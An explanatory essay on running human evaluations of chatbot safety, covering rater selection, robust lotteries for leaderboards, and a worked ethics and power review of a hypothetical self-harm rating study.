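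The main argument for giving more weight to *those most affected* is that they bear the harm and may recognise threats that others miss, as with the lynching-tree reply. But someone has to decide who is affected. A joke about a religion concerns its believers, and also former believers who want to be able to criticise it. Members of a group also disagree with each other. About 30% of Black raters didn't call the lynching-tree reply unsafe. Relying on the people a reply targets also gives them more of the most upsetting work.

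The case for using expert raters is strongest when a rating depends on facts. Most people can't tell whether a suggested dose of medicine is dangerous, and a large, representative sample of them won't do any better. Expertise is a weaker basis for judging what is offensive. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, raters trained in safety policy often passed images that a diverse pool of raters considered biased.

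It seems reasonable to match the judges to the question, with experts for medical accuracy and the targeted group for insults. But many replies raise both kinds of question, and people who accept this division can still disagree about how many members of a small group must object before a company blocks something for everyone. A team should decide whose judgments it wants to measure before it recruits raters, and it should publish the rate for each group so that readers who would have chosen differently can reweight the results.

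### Combining groups that disagree

A leaderboard usually gives each chatbot one strength score and ranks them by it, even when groups of raters prefer different chatbots. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an alternative from voting theory. A *lottery* gives each chatbot a probability of being chosen. A *maximal lottery* sets those probabilities so that, on average, the chosen chatbot wins at least half its comparisons against any fixed opponent.

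The researchers illustrate this with two language groups and three models, here called A, B and C.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
| B or C | 80% prefer B | 80% prefer B |
| A or C | 80% prefer A | 80% prefer C |

English speakers clearly favour model A. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, so no ranking fits them, and their maximal lottery gives each model a one-third chance of being chosen.

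Pooling the groups means that a small chance difference in how many raters come from each can greatly change the result. If 51% of raters speak English, A narrowly beats C overall and the maximal lottery always chooses A. If 49% do, C narrowly beats A, and the lottery gives A and C almost a 50% chance each and B about 1%. Choosing A also serves Spanish speakers badly, since 80% of them prefer C to A.

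Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which make the worst result any group could get as good as possible. In this example, the robust lottery chooses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

| Choice | Lowest win rate among English speakers | Lowest win rate among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 20% |
| A two-thirds, B one-third | 40% | 40% |

Spanish speakers gain 20 points and English speakers lose 10. The researchers found a similar trade-off in real votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard, when they grouped voters by the language of their prompts. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over four models. This raised the win rate for the worst-served language group and modestly lowered it for the best-served group.

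A robust lottery is useful to a company that can offer several models or wants a shortlist instead of a single winner. The team still has to decide which groups deserve protection. Dividing voters by language doesn't protect older people within each language group, and if a group is very small, its apparent preferences may be mostly noise. A lottery also doesn't suit a safety team's verdict on a single reply, because blocking an insult for a random third of users would not be a sensible compromise between people who find it harmless and people who don't.

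## How does a team review its own protocol?

Before recruiting raters, a team reviews its protocol to check whether the study can answer its question without mistreating them. The order of the checks matters because early decisions limit later ones. Work on the consent form is wasted if the study turns out to be too small to answer its question.

A hypothetical US university team wants to know whether a new chatbot gives fewer unsafe replies about self-harm than the old one. The team sends both chatbots the same 150 messages and collects 300 replies. Five people will judge each reply safe or unsafe, at an estimated two minutes per rating. About 40% of the replies are graphic, meaning they describe injuries or methods in detail. The team hasn't decided whether to hire 60 raters or 15.

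| | 60 raters | 15 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per rater | 25 | 100 |
| Graphic replies per rater | 10 | 40 |
| Rating time per rater | 50 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Graphic replies read, all raters together | 600 | 600 |

A colleague from outside the project agrees to review the plan.

### Is the study worth running?

The reviewer starts with the planned analysis. She asks which result would change the team's decision, and whether 300 replies are enough to find it. If the old chatbot's unsafe rate is 20% and the team hopes the new one's is 15%, the number of replies needed from each chatbot, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

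7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² = 902

where 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance. The team has 150 from each, enough to detect a fall from 20% to about 9%. The calculation is rough because it treats every verdict as independent.

If the team expects a small improvement, the plan needs revision, because 60 people would read about self-harm for a result that would probably be inconclusive. Enlarging the study to 1,800 replies would make it large enough to detect a small improvement, but would raise the number of graphic readings from 600 to 3,600. Keeping 300 replies and cutting the ratings per reply from five to three would lower the number of graphic readings to 360, but make the verdicts less reliable. In this case the team decides that only a large improvement would justify switching chatbots, so it keeps the 300 replies.

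The reviewer next checks the study's legal status. The team wants to ask raters whether they have ever self-harmed and to test whether this affects their ratings, which makes the raters human subjects under nearly any reading of the US rule. The graphic material also makes it hard to claim the exemption for harmless interventions. The reviewer therefore asks for the ethics board's written decision instead of accepting the team's own opinion that the study is low-risk. She also checks that the board reviewed the current plan. If it approved 60 raters and the team later hires 15, each person's exposure quadruples, and the team needs to tell the board.

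### Ten graphic replies or forty?

Hiring 60 raters means less exposure for each of them, but it also exposes 45 more people.

Suppose 5% of the people who sign up would be badly upset by ten graphic replies, despite the warning. With 60 raters reading ten each, the team should expect to upset three people, and the chance of upsetting at least one is 95%. With 15 raters reading 40 each, the team would upset fewer than one person on average if the risk per rater stayed at 5%, but it would probably be higher. At 20%, this plan would also upset three people on average, so the larger pool is better if quadrupling the exposure more than quadruples the risk.

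Nobody knows whether it does. The reviewer still prefers 60 raters because a 50-minute session is easier to abandon than a job of more than three hours, and a larger pool makes the result depend less on a few strict or lenient people. The team should record this choice as a judgement call.

If software assigns the replies at random, one or two of the 60 raters will probably get 15 or more graphic ones, well above the average of ten. Even if every rater gets exactly ten, shuffling them among the other 15 replies will give about 70% of raters at least three in a row. The reviewer asks to see the assignment list and sends the plan back unless every rater gets exactly ten graphic replies, with no more than two in a row. This restriction makes the order slightly less random, which is acceptable as long as it applies equally to both chatbots' replies.

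She also asks how the team knows that 40% of the replies are graphic. Either a person read and sorted them, or an AI model sorted them and may have missed some. The people who sort replies and test the task also see graphic content, so they need the same limits as the raters.

### Consent text and pay

The reviewer wants the exact wording of the consent form and evidence that people understand it. A simple test is to have a few people read the form, then ask how many graphic replies they would see and what they would earn if they stopped after the fifth. If they can't answer, the form needs rewriting. A warning that mentions only "sensitive content" would fail this test. One that mentions 25 replies about self-harm, ten of them with detailed descriptions of injuries or methods, would probably pass.

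Pay should come from a pilot, a small trial run of the whole task. The plan offers $15 for 50 minutes, or $18 an hour. But in the pilot, people take 2.6 minutes per reply, plus 12 minutes for the consent form, training and a debriefing:

25 × 2.6 + 12 = 77 minutes

At $15 per session, raters would earn $11.69 an hour. To keep its promise of $18 an hour, the team has to pay $23.10 per session. Even then, roughly half the raters will take longer than the pilot's typical time and earn less than $18 an hour. McKee recommends monitoring how long sessions take and paying a bonus for overtime, which makes up the shortfall.

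Spreading the work over more people also costs more, because each rater needs 12 minutes of preparation. Preparation takes 12 hours for 60 raters and 3 hours for 15, and the extra 9 hours cost $162. This is a small price for cutting each rater's exposure by three-quarters.

### Design checks and the choice of raters

The reviewer asks for screenshots of the task and a file showing the order of every rater's items. Each rater should see 12 or 13 replies from each chatbot, in mixed order and without the chatbots' names. The reviewer returns the plan if all the old chatbot's replies come first, if "unsafe" has no definition, or if raters can't tell whether they are judging the user's message or the reply.

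Choosing raters is harder. People who have self-harmed may notice dangers that others miss, such as a reply that sounds kind but makes an injury seem normal. The material may also hurt them most. If they make up 10% of the population, a random pool of 60 raters would include about six of them, who would read 60 of the 600 graphic items. The team wants to recruit 20 so that it can compare their ratings with everyone else's, and those 20 would read 200 of the items.

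That is a lot to ask for a weak comparison, because each reply would get fewer than two ratings from this group on average, far too few to show which replies they judge differently. The reviewer suggests paying three or four people with this experience to help write the instructions and comment on a few replies they have agreed to read. Others who have self-harmed could still sign up as raters on the same terms as anyone else, without having to disclose it.

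Dropping the comparison means the team can't measure a difference that may be important. If the team considers that difference its main question, it should design a separate study for it, with enough people and closer support. Without the comparison, the raters' legal status may also change, but the reviewer still wants the board's decision.

Clinicians could judge whether a reply is medically dangerous but not how it would feel to an ordinary user, so the team has to decide whether "unsafe" refers to the medical danger or to how the reply feels.

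### Rules for excluding raters and stopping the study

Suppose the team waits until it has collected the data to decide how to treat careless raters. It could drop ratings that took less than 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and drop anyone who failed one attention check or only those who failed two. It could then count a reply as unsafe when three of the five raters flag it, or when any one does. These choices allow 12 analyses, and a team that has seen all 12 results may be tempted to justify the one it likes.

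The reviewer asks for the exclusion rules in writing, preferably as a finished analysis script, before the first rater starts. The rules should also cover raters who leave early. If six raters stop halfway, about 75 ratings will be missing, and the team must already have decided whether to recruit replacements or accept fewer ratings for some replies. These rules should not affect pay, except in clear cases of fraud.

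A stopping rule needs a person to make the decision as well as a threshold. In this plan, the team pauses after the first ten raters, or as soon as anyone reports serious distress, and a named colleague with no stake in the result decides whether to continue. If none of the first ten reports serious distress, that is only mildly reassuring. Even if the task seriously distressed 10% of raters, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no cases among the first ten. The colleague shouldn't know which chatbot is ahead, because stopping when the results look favorable can bias them.

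McKee also recommends ending with an open question for any other comments. In a study about self-harm, a rater might use it to disclose that they are in danger, so someone who knows how to respond has to read the comments the same day. Reviewers should therefore send back a plan to launch on Friday evening and check the data on Monday.

The reviewer checks the report last, asking for an empty results table to see quickly what the team has forgotten. The table should have space for the number of raters who started, left and were excluded, their actual hourly pay, the board's decision, and any changes to the plan. The team should also commit to publishing the result if the new chatbot does worse.

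### Errors that a good plan won't prevent

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in every published experiment selected for repetition. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs, decided which participants to exclude as they went along, or published numbers that didn't match their data.

Written exclusion rules would have helped with the improvised exclusions but not with the wrong outputs, because someone can load the wrong file even when the plan describes the right one. Reiter lists similar problems, including buggy code, confusing interfaces and raters who don't understand the task. He recommends a small pilot, which would reveal many of these problems.

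A rehearsal with fake data can catch other errors. The team could enter ratings that mark every reply from the old chatbot unsafe and every reply from the new one safe. If the analysis script doesn't report unsafe rates of 100% for the old chatbot and 0% for the new one, something is wrong. The fake replies should also contain labels such as "old chatbot, reply 17", so a mix-up is obvious on the screen.

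*(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) argues for automating as much of an experiment as is practical, because many mistakes come from doing the steps by hand. Automation should reduce copying errors and forgotten steps, but a bug in the script affects every rater, so rehearsing the experiment becomes more important.

### What the planning tools catch

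Teams can use the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), the most detailed existing list of questions for human evaluation. Researchers can fill in most of it before the study, according to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which recommends publishing a plan in advance. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) says that teams should ideally complete the current version once the design is final, then leave the design alone and update the form only for unforeseen changes, such as losing a rater.

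HEDS covers measurement thoroughly, including the power analysis, how the team selected the outputs, whether the researchers knew the raters or did the rating themselves, and the exact question raters saw on the screen. Its ethics section has only four questions, which cover committee approval, personal data, highly sensitive data, and impact assessments. McKee's guidelines, by contrast, have plenty on how to treat participants but little on how to avoid biased answers.

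The table shows which faults in the self-harm plan each would bring up directly.

| Fault in the plan | HEDS 3.0 | McKee's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Too few replies to detect the difference | Yes | No |
| No rules for excluding raters | Yes | No |
| Researchers rate their own chatbot | Yes | No |
| Real pay below the promised hourly rate | No | Yes |
| Consent form doesn't explain the risks | No | Yes |
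| Raters can't ask questions during the task | Yes | Yes |
| One chatbot's replies always come first | No | No |

Together, the two make a decent review, apart from the last row. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws et al., 2021) helps with that kind of problem through 12 questions about how a task could trigger biases such as anchoring, but it is meant to improve answers and doesn't check raters' welfare.

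The HEDS instructions for stating the number of raters exclude anyone whose ratings the team later discarded. A study that hired 60 people and discarded the ratings of 20 of them would report 40 raters, which could mislead readers, so the team should report both figures.

In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider area, from choosing a problem to monitoring a finished product. They suggest naming a "responsible party" to examine the decisions at every stage, which is useful because a check is easy to skip when nobody in particular is responsible for it. They concentrate on the harms that AI systems do to users and society. They also explicitly decline to say which choices are right, so a team can follow the playbook carefully and still make a poor decision about exposure.

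All these tools take time. Belz and Thomson concede that HEDS is slow to complete, especially the first time, but argue that the greater rigour is worth it. A team studying football summaries might reasonably object to spending longer on the forms than on the ratings, but an afternoon of paperwork is not excessive for a study that involves 600 readings of graphic material about self-harm.

### Does self-review work?

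A team can fill in every form honestly and still miss flaws in its own plan. The best evidence on this comes from Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before they receive certain AI grants. They write a statement about their project's risks and how they will reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responds.

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of Stanford's scheme. The panel raised new ethical issues on 26 of the 35 smaller projects, even though the researchers had just written an ethics statement for each. In early versions of the scheme, researchers also tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Stanford required them to describe what they would do about it. One engineer described the task as "trying to figure out [how to] poke holes in your own story."

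These findings suggest that self-review misses many issues, though a second panel might also have found new ones. Nobody measured how serious the issues were.

It is less clear how much the panel improved the research. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review reports that 58% of respondents to a survey covering 23 of the 35 projects felt the process had influenced their design (95% interval 37% to 77%). Of 16 researchers interviewed, four named a concrete change they had made, and six others were still at an early stage but expected an effect. One said that the panel's comments on data collection might have changed the project, but the data had already been collected.

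All of this is self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what the researchers would have done without the scheme. Some had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The scheme also covers risks to society and leaves risks to participants to the university's ethics board, so it is only indirect evidence about rating studies.

Review after the work is done seems to achieve much less. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced 446 papers that were rejected by the ICLR conference or withdrawn after a reviewer flagged an ethical concern. When the papers reappeared, 217 showed no visible response to the concern, 153 had mainly wording changes, and only 76 (17%) had changes to their methods or procedures, such as added consent or the removal of identifying details.

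Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might easily miss it.

The 17% doesn't measure how often ethical review succeeds, because some of the flags were probably mistaken and the study couldn't count authors who abandoned a project after being flagged. The flags also covered every kind of ethical concern, not only the treatment of raters. But the result fits the Stanford researcher's experience. By the time a paper exists, the raters have already finished reading the replies.

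Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethical review before the full paper, and requiring researchers to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. A team can do something similar by keeping a list of objections and the team's answers, and giving it to the next reviewer.

### Outside reviewers, raters and complaints

Outside review works better if it doesn't depend on the team asking for it. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute whose grants require ethics review, argues that a compulsory process reaches researchers who would never volunteer. Its scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals by then. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the EU research programme started with a self-assessment, followed by ethics screening by two or more independent experts. For one type of grant, staff also looked at proposals that raised no immediate issues,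 to decide whether they needed screening. This is sensible because a team that has overlooked a problem won't declare it.

McKee recommends a review group whose members are paid and have no stake in the result. The group would include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics. He also suggests asking colleagues for informal comments, because an ethics committee may not know how current AI models behave or notice a weak study design.

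Former raters would be a useful addition to the review. They know which instructions confuse people and which tasks take longer than the team estimated. They can't speak for every rater, though, and those who hope for more work may be reluctant to criticise the team. Hiring them through a third party would help.

For the self-harm study, two outside reviewers might spend three hours each at $60 an hour, and two former raters two hours each at $18. That comes to $432, or about 31% of the $1,386 the team will pay its 60 raters. The delay from the review may matter more than the money. Stanford HAI says ethical review takes time and expertise, and suggests adding one or two people to an existing panel instead of setting up a separate one. A team that runs similar studies every month could have the outside reviewers check a standard protocol once, then consult them again only when the material,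 the raters or the exposure changes.

Raters also need a way to complain to someone other than the people who pay them. The contact could be the university's ethics office or, at a company, an outside ombudsman. Anonymous complaints protect raters who fear losing work, but they are harder to investigate, and someone still has to answer them. A lack of complaints proves little if raters don't know about the contact or don't trust them.

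Finally, the reviewer should return when the study is over. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, warn that advance approval can become a "tick box" exercise and propose also reviewing research afterwards. For the self-harm study, an hour would be enough to compare the plan with the raters' actual pay, exposure, departures and complaints. This review would come too late to help those 60 people, but the team can use it to set limits for its next study.
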